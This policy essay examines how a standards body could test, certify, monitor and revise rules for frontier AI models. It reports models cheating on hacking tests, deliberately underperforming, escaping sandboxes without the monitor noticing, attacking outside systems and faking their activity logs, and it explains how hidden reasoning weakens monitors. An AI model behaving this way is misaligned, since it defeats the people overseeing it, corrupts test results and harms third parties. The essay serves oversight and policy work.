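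These figures assume the attempts are independent. If testers run the same simulated network 59 times, they learn a lot about that network and not much about others. Suppose they spread the 59 attempts over ten networks, and a model either always succeeds or always fails on a given network. They then have ten pieces of evidence, not 59, and can rule out only rates above about 26%. Adding networks would help much more than adding attempts, but it is also more expensive.

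The wording of a task can affect the result even more than the number of attempts. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack simulated open-source projects that were outside its assignment. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited internet access. With samples this large, chance can't explain the difference. Under a 5% limit, whether the model passed would depend on which instructions the test used.

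Some models also cheat. AISI ran five models through 475 hacking tests each, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates between 7.8% and 14.1%. The models looked up answers online, attacked systems outside the task or searched the testing software for the solution. AISI treats these rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. Cheating can make a model look better at the intended task than it is, so it might lead to a wrongful refusal. But a tester can't just discard those runs. When AISI accidentally set one model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which is the sort of ability the test was meant to find.

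A model that deliberately does badly is worse for the standard, because the error then favours release. Suppose a model can succeed in 20% of attempts but recognises the test and holds back nine times out of ten. Its measured rate would be 2%, and it would pass the 153-attempt test about 63% of the time, although its real rate is four times the limit. Running more attempts would not correct the error and would make the wrong result look more certain.

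According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's trends report, models could deliberately underperform when told to, but there was no evidence that they did so spontaneously. OpenAI's later report on GPT-6 Astra, however, describes examples of strategic underperformance, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, though OpenAI said this didn't mean that the model routinely deceived users.

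Models seem to notice when they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real-use sessions studied. These figures suggest that some test conditions are easy to tell from ordinary work, but they don't measure how often models hold back, because a model that suspects a test may still do its best.

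### Tests that run out and models that are harder to watch

A test also stops being useful when models solve nearly everything in it. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber tests, which would take a human expert up to 12 hours. AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, and GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it".

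Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why this keeps happening. They define a test item's usefulness as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. As c rises, testers learn less and less from easy items, and they learn little from a leaked item at any difficulty. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing harder items rises faster and faster. The high cost of Zero Energy fits that assumption, but one test doesn't prove it.

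New test items can restore some of a benchmark's ability to distinguish between models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability tested, but not how much more it has. The lower score would be far more useful for setting a pass mark, because it leaves room to see whether the next model is better.

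Evaluators also need to see how a model reached its result. They usually have another model read its actions and its written reasoning, looking for cheating or deliberate failure. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

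*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The most for earlier models was about six minutes. A model with this ability could also deliberately fail a test without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. Newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

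AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The result still makes a pass mark harder to trust, because a tester who can't reliably catch escapes might also miss a model that fails a test on purpose.

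Letting a monitor read a model's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning, according to Exame. GPT-6 Astra's explanations may have persuaded the monitor, but OpenAI gave neither a reason nor the number of cases. Other researchers have found that reading the reasoning helps.

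### Certifying a model or its developer

Because tests are this uncertain, a body might prefer to certify a developer's practices. The FRONTIER Act does this for the largest developers and sets no score that each model must reach, whereas Hassabis would eventually require every frontier model to pass a test.

Certifying the model means assessing what people will actually use. This matters because a developer can follow excellent procedures and still build something dangerous. Another laboratory can also repeat a test more easily than an inspection of a company's management. But the certificate applies to a model with particular tools, instructions and computing limits. If the developer later adds a new tool, the old result may no longer hold. Testers also can't cover every situation. OpenAI said in December, in a post quoted by РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*,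 that it wanted models to behave well in "far more situations than we can ever test".

A review of the developer's process can continue as the model changes, and can cover models that the company uses only internally. Reviewers can also catch problems that a score doesn't show, such as a team that spent two days on elicitation when it needed two months, or dropped the runs that went badly. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and testing software, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list is a good one, though OpenAI has an interest in this approach because it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for outside assessors.

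Someone assessing a company's process still relies indirectly on the same weak tests. If nobody can tell whether a model held back on a test, even a well-run company can't. "Adequate" is also a vaguer standard than "at most three successes in 153 attempts", and a developer would find it easier to dispute.

Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that breaks into a realistic network once, without cheating, has the ability to do so, but 311 failures are evidence only about the networks and instructions tested, and only if the model tried. A standard can therefore impose stricter duties after a bad result, but should be slower to lift them after a good one. AISI's findings on monitoring also give it little reason to drop its early reluctance to certify models as safe.

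There is a case for certifying the process and making the tests a compulsory part of it. Before starting, the developer would have to register how many attempts it will make. It would also have to keep every result and let someone else choose some of the tasks. An assessor could check all of this without deciding whether the model is safe.

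## What data does the body need, and how can it get them?

To learn whether its standard works, a body has to compare test results with what happens afterward, because a model can pass every test and still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers a month later. The companies it oversees hold most of the evidence. No federal law requires developers to send anyone their full test results, whereas courts must send the U.S. Sentencing Commission their records of every federal sentence.

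### From test results to real harm

Results from outside testers are the easiest to compare, because the same people can run the same test on every model. Developers' own evaluations cover far more, since developers also test unfinished versions during training. The body needs both, partly because differences between them are informative. Suppose a developer reports two successes in 153 attempts at a simulated break-in, and the body's testers get twelve. Chance would rarely produce so wide a gap. One side probably gave the model better tools or prompts, and the standard's instructions on elicitation need tightening.

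Tests run at release don't cover what a model does inside the company that built it. One of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had not been released. Fortune reported that OpenAI later paused some internal work on Astra after the model reached a safety threshold for cyberattacks. The body therefore needs to know which models a developer uses internally, what it uses them for, and what permissions they have.

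Incident reports should cover near misses, such as a model that tries to leave its test environment and fails, because the body can learn from these before anyone is hurt. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A developer that has 100 incidents and detects 80% of them would report 80, while one that has 300 and detects 10% would report 30 and look safer. So the body also has to ask how each developer monitors its models.

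Data on outcomes after release are the hardest to collect. A developer can see how customers use a model on its own servers, but nobody can see everything that people do with downloaded weights, so most of the evidence about open-weight models has to come from victims, police and insurers. Besides harms, the body should look for useful models that its standard delayed for no good reason, since incident reports don't cover those cases.

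### One incident, from report to changed test

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no open route to the internet. According to a California State Assembly paper, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, the software connecting the environment to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The intrusion went on for several days and involved thousands of actions before Hugging Face detected it.

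An investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its internal investigation on 26 August. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and quicker intervention when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

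Those changes were at one company. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The lessons would therefore have been more useful in a common standard.

A body with the full reports could have turned each finding into a requirement. The proxy had an unknown flaw, so the standard could require outside experts to attack the barrier before any model is run behind it. Agents faked their logs, so the standard could require a second record that agents can't edit. The models went looking for answers, so the body could add a test that leaves a route to the answer key in a simulated network and counts how often a model takes it. AISI's test with simulated open-source projects worked similarly.

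The body would then run the new test on later models and check whether those that scored badly also caused more incidents. It would also need to re-examine old scores, in case earlier models had found the answers.

All this depends on investigators getting access quickly. On 28 July METR published a proposal on the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might require. A standard could settle those terms before any developer has an incident to hide.

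### Agreements, duties and market access

Voluntary agreements are the quickest way to get data, and developers may be franker when they have chosen to take part. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 included autonomy, deception and hacking. But the developer decides what to share and can stop sharing it. Nguyen and colleagues complain that companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. They propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and model access, including access to unreleased systems, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

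A statutory duty to provide data binds even developers who would rather not take part, and can make all developers report in the same format. Under the FRONTIER Act, the very largest developers would have to give their IVO access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on that access, so readers would know what it couldn't examine. But developers' lawyers will read the duty narrowly, so the body may get only what the legislature thought to list.

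The body has the most leverage when developers can't sell a model without handing over the data it needs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer couldn't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement contains little more than the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, which is trivial to a company spending billions. Congress could add test results to the statement, though it would also need a much larger penalty.

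All three methods work best when the body already knows what to ask for. People working inside a company can come across problems that nobody outside suspected.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff computers, office space and access to its internal systems. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The two arrangements differ most in how much the assessors may look at without asking. The table compares METR's terms with those of Apollo Research, a safety research group. METR's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo's come mostly from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

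| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers |
| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; talks with others need OpenAI's involvement |
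| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Assessor's reply | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic gives less trusted evaluators weaker rights, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish. One of these is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

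At OpenAI, assessors publish their own reports, but the company can ask them to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo, one of the assessors, also can't publish anything it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. This restriction is arguably reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

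The other three assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomed the work but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

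Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. OpenAI is right that there are no standards, and that is a good reason for a public body to write some.

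Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates its assessors' independence. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right of entry, and the bank can't choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors. However, bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, while METR will publish its findings. A standards body could appoint the assessors itself and require a public report. It would also need the underlying evidence, because it couldn't redesign a test from published conclusions alone.

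### What developers must report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later laws, since legislators may choose the wrong rule if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The table compares the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties with those of SB 53, as summarised in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

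| Duty | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Who receives reports | State Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death or injury | Counts even if nobody is hurt |
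| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | Counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary accepts |
| Anonymised annual report | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, per day |

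Both also cover the theft of model weights and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Both let members of the public submit reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Its reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

California's definition of a reportable incident failed its first big test. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law and AI concluded that three of the law's four categories didn't apply and that the fourth, deception, might, though this was far from clear. The agents had faked logs, but lawyers could dispute whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public learned of the attack because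 OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it counts any loss of control. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so the Under Secretary would have to decide whether, for example, a model that escapes for ten seconds counts. Neither text clearly covers a failed escape, which is the kind of near miss a standard-setter would most want to know about.

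OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November the state published its own recommendations for new legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

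Figures on reports received aren't available yet, and the state's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The nearest substitute is a count from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. That count comes from one side in a dispute, and it doesn't show how many of the 80 incidents the law required OpenAI to report.

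### Trade secrets, classified findings and spies

The details that a developer most wants to hide are often the ones an assessor needs. For example, a developer's training methods may be its main advantage over competitors and also the reason its model learned to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report.

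Someone also has to stop developers from redacting too much. Under the FRONTIER Act, the published version of an IVO's report would have to describe and justify each redaction. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

Classified findings need a different arrangement, because the developer may not be allowed to see them. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. If a model found a way to shut down a power grid, the public would learn that it had crossed the cyber threshold, and the developer would learn which safeguards had failed. Only cleared officials would see the method. Nguyen and colleagues want these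 levels in place from the first day, because officials tend to classify more over time when nobody has set limits. A small cleared group could also help improve the tests, without writing them, by passing on intelligence about real attackers.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have secure facilities and depend on Defense Department money rather than developers' money, so they would be a better check on industry than on the government. Disclosure levels also can't force an administration to publish. The White House was able to pause CAISI's reports even though they were unclassified.

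A body with early access to every developer's models would attract foreign spies. METR has had two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The simplest defence is to hold less data, which the body could do by testing models on the developers' own servers and keeping the results without ever taking a copy of the weights.

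Held-out tests are harder to protect when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can record every question and the test may not stay secret after its first use. Moving the model to the body's computers would protect the questions but expose the weights. For most tests, it seems better to leave the weights where they are and replace the questions, since replacing a stolen set takes months of work but stolen weights can't be recovered.

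The body can check for leaks by mixing used questions with new ones of similar difficulty. If a model solves 80 of 100 used questions but only 60 of 100 new ones, the gap is unlikely to be luck, and the used questions have probably leaked. With only 20 questions of each kind, the same gap of 20 percentage points could easily be luck.

### Reporting without punishment

Developers have a reason to keep quiet about incidents if reporting them can lead to penalties. Aviation had this problem in the 1970s. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

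The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it. NASA has received more than two million reports.

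California seems to have taken the opposite approach with OpenAI, suing the company less than four months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers at other companies may well conclude that saying less is safer. But companies hadn't reported promptly when there were no penalties, either. According to Reuters, AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

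The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports directly to participating state attorneys general, who could sue for violations of the bill's reporting rules. California's emergency office can pass reports on to other state agencies. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, but this keeps them from journalists and competitors more than from prosecutors.

Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Removing a name usually hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a report of a model escaping through a proxy and attacking a model-hosting site would identify the company at once. Immunity from penalties would therefore matter more than anonymity, and the engineers who report would need protection from their employers. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely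 on the METR investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not this was justified, their colleagues may now hesitate to talk to an assessor.

A developer could abuse immunity by reporting its own recklessness to escape punishment. The aviation rules suggest how to prevent that. Developers would have to report serious incidents, would face penalties for concealing them, and would get no immunity for the harm. A developer that promptly reported a near miss would be protected, unless it had acted deliberately or kept making the same mistake. An office with no enforcement powers would receive these reports and tell the test writers what went wrong, without giving the developer's name to the people who impose fines.

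## How should standards be revised as models change?

Incident reports and test results are of little use if the body can't change its standard until after developers have replaced the models that were reported on or tested. But a quick change can bind people who had no chance to point out its faults. The body therefore has to decide which changes can skip the usual procedure.

### How long revision takes

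An American agency normally has to use notice and comment to change a rule. The new rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 if its economic effects are large. The comments can be valuable because a developer may know that a proposed test won't run properly on its systems, and an outsider may notice that the draft favours the company that helped write it.

Estimates of how long federal rulemaking takes vary a good deal. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 rules from health, safety, environmental and financial regulators. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14, though the sample wasn't representative. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen put the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that the average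 rose to 4.4 years when the agency first asked the public whether to write a rule.

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* fairly objects that complaints about slow rule-making often rest on anecdotes. An agency with a clear mandate might finish a rule as quickly as the fastest in GAO's sample, but it would struggle to go much faster, because White House review alone typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Chapter 6*.

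International technical standards are no quicker. A planner from ISO, whose members are national standards organisations, allows three years by default and two on an accelerated track. At the main voting stages, two thirds of the committee's participating members must approve the text, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. The shortest path shown in Standards Norway's training document *Opplæringstrinn II* takes nine months and skips the early committee drafts.

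Hassabis wants the tests in his proposed Standards Body updated "perhaps quarterly to start". The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to issue the first versions of three sets of rules, which cover developers' frameworks, the licensing of assessors, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties. The Under Secretary must then review the framework rules every year and the coverage thresholds every two years, but has no deadline for finishing a revision.

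A threshold change can't take effect until 180 days after publication. This delay doesn't apply to the other rules, and the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds, so the delay postpones relief for developers rather than new burdens.

### One developer's releases in 2026

Anthropic's release dates show what these timetables would mean in practice. The company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It restricted the related Mythos 5 to vetted users (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Suppose testers found that day that the models solved every task in a standard's hacking test.

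endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, lists six Anthropic releases from September to November. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. The table counts how many of these models would have come out before a replacement test. For waits that end after December, it assumes that the pace of these six since June, one every 25 or 26 days, continues.

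| Timetable | Wait | Change in force | Models released first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve test, written in advance | 30 days | 9 July 2026 | 0 |
| Quarterly update, longest wait | 3 months | 9 September 2026 | 1 |
| Rule-making in 180 days | 180 days, before the usual delay of 30 or 60 | 6 December 2026 at the earliest | 6 |
| Sentencing Commission's cycle | About 17 months | November 2027 | About 20 |
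| International standard, accelerated | 2 years | June 2028 | About 29 |
| Average significant rule, Public Citizen's figure | 2.4 years | Late 2028 | About 34 |
| International standard, default | 3 years | June 2029 | About 43 |
| FRONTIER Act threshold, just after a review | 2 years, then 180 days to write the rule and 180 before it binds | June 2029 | About 43 |
| Average rule in GAO's 2009 sample | 4 years | June 2030 | About 57 |

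The counts overstate the problem somewhat. Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models, might not count as a frontier model. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, so if the 5.2 models are related in the same way, testers could measure their underlying abilities once. An outdated test also doesn't make a model unsafe. But the counts cover only one developer's releases, and even a rule-making that met a 180-day deadline would have come too late for all six.

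### Ways to revise faster

Fixed review dates are the simplest way to keep standards current. Developers can plan for them, and officials can't ignore a standard for years. But a new model might make a test useless the week after a review, and reviewers may still leave an outdated standard unchanged.

Events can also trigger revisions between reviews. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if new technology makes the assessor's methods obsolete. Assessors must also explain how their tests will keep pace before they can get a licence. But revocation is so harsh that officials might put off deciding that a method is obsolete. A numerical trigger would be easier to use because nobody would have to admit that the old test had failed. For example, the standard could require a switch to a reserve test within 30 days of any model solving 80% of the tasks.

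Temporary restrictions can expire. Under the bill, a provisional emergency order against a model lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Commerce Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. Letting a whole standard expire would be dangerous, however. For more than three years, the Sentencing Commission had too few members to amend its guidelines, and if they had expired during that time, courts would have had none.

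An agency can also issue an interim rule first and take comments afterwards if it has "good cause", for instance because waiting would be impracticable or against the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major interim rules that agencies issued without a prior draft between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of them, but issued no final rule for 64 of the 116 (55%), so an interim text often becomes the permanent one. An interim evaluation standard would need an expiry date, perhaps a year away, to make the body issue a final one.

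Agencies can make routine corrections through a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone submits an adverse comment. GAO found 12 major direct final rules, and agencies withdrew none of them. This procedure would suit fixing a faulty task or a typing error in a scoring formula, but a single hostile developer could block any more ambitious change by submitting an adverse comment.

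Agencies can usually issue guidance faster than a rule because US law doesn't require public comment on general policy statements or interpretations. Careful agencies often take comments anyway. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a 90-day comment period, running until 22 February, on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives a user. That is longer than the ten weeks in which Anthropic released all six models.

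The most promising method is to write the standard in layers that change at different speeds. A law fixes the aim, a rule sets the level of risk that triggers further duties, and a technical annex lists the tests. Staff can then replace a test without amending the law. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this pattern, with the tests in the assessors' plans. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a similar NIST draft for voluntary use, a four-stage method within which organisations build their own tests. However, a new test in the annex can change the level of risk that the standard allows, even if the rule stays the same.

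### Retiring a test

A standards body needs to write its next test well before models solve everything in the current one. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. It was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale and CAISI had announced 20 months earlier, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models scored about 67%, which leaves some room to measure later models. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has also begun grading models on data it keeps from the public.

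Before retiring the old test, the body should run both tests on the same models so that it can convert scores between them. Suppose a model solves 90% of the old tasks and 50% of the new ones. Its odds of success are nine to one on the old test and one to one on the new test, so the old odds are nine times the new odds. If a later model solves 80% of the new tasks, its odds are four to one. Its odds on the old test would be about 36 to one, a score of 97%.

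The pass mark needs the same conversion. If the old threshold was two successes in ten attempts, or odds of one to four, the equivalent on the new test is odds of one to 36, or just under 3%. If the drafters kept the 20% figure, a model could succeed at up to 69% of the old tasks without crossing the threshold. The release standard would be much weaker even though its wording had not changed.

This conversion assumes that both tests measure the same skill, so the body should base it on several models. The body also has to start the conversion before models solve nearly every task on the old test. On a test of 100 tasks, a model that solves 99 has odds of success of 99 to one, and a model that solves 97 has odds of about 32 to one. Two lucky successes could therefore triple the estimate of how much harder the new test is.

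Open-weight models are good reference points because testers can keep copies indefinitely, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model. Each result should include the test's version number and the testing conditions. The body should also publish a log of changes and its reasons for them, without revealing held-out questions.

A retired test can still be useful as a quick check. If a new frontier model fails tasks that its predecessors solved easily, it may be deliberately underperforming.

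### Models approved under an older version

Developers keep models in service long after a test would have changed. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates of 22 January 2027 for Opus 4.5, whose version number is dated 1 November 2025, and 30 November 2026 for Sonnet 4.5, whose version number is dated 29 September 2025. Both models retire at least 14 months after their version dates, which is long enough for four quarterly updates to a test. Open-weight models have no retirement date because users keep their copies.

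If old approvals lasted indefinitely, developers would have a reason to rush models out before a stricter version of the standard arrived. Cancelling them at once would harm customers who had built products on an approved model. A reasonable compromise would be to let approvals lapse after a year unless the model passes the current version. If the body changed the test because an incident had exposed a serious danger, it could order an immediate retest. Anthropic gave customers about 60 days' notice before retiring two models, which suggests that a similar notice period might work when an old model fails and the danger isn't urgent.

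A retest can produce a different result even if the model hasn't changed, because evaluators get better at eliciting its capabilities. The body could save money by starting with the most capable older models. If an open-weight model fails a retest, the body can still use the result to warn people who defend computer networks.

### NIST's attempt to speed up standards

NIST has tried to shorten the formal standards process by doing more of the work beforehand. In March 2025 it launched a pilot project to write "zero drafts", detailed preliminary texts that standards organisations can take up as proposals. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and revises a full draft before handing it over. According to Dunietz in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST repeatedly hears that people want some of these standards as soon as possible and that they want a very wide range of experts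 to contribute. Including that many experts usually makes it harder to produce standards quickly.

NIST published the first draft, on documenting models and datasets, in July 2026, 16 months after the launch. It took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The second draft, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July. The finished version won't specify what a hacking test should contain, because NIST plans a general framework that doesn't focus on specific methods.

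A standards organisation can also rewrite whatever NIST submits, and will then need time to approve it. It is too early to judge whether NIST's project saves time overall. According to Standards Norway, a standards project on the default path takes two years to reach its first national ballot on a full text. NIST's project could save time if a good draft shortens that period.

### Measuring whether a standard works

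Revising standards faster is worthwhile only if the new versions are better, and there is little evidence on whether they are, for standards of any kind. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, found no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards promote innovation and trust. Its November 2024 draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), quoted NIST's observation that most standards organisations don't track the impact of their standards after completing them.

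Lane proposes that drafters first write down how they expect a standard to work, from the experts' time spent writing it to the text, its adoption and its eventual benefits. Evaluators would then estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose serious incidents at developers that adopt a standard fall from 40 a year to 30, while incidents at similar developers that don't adopt it rise from 40 to 50. If the adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, the standard prevented 20 incidents a year, rather than the ten suggested by a before-and-after comparison of the adopters alone.

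Economists have long used this kind of comparison to study aid programmes, but Lane notes that nobody has applied it to standards. With frontier AI, the hardest part would be finding a comparison group. A binding standard would cover every frontier developer, and those that adopt a voluntary one early are probably more careful to begin with. Downloads and citations can roughly indicate how many people use a standard, but they don't measure whether it prevents harm.

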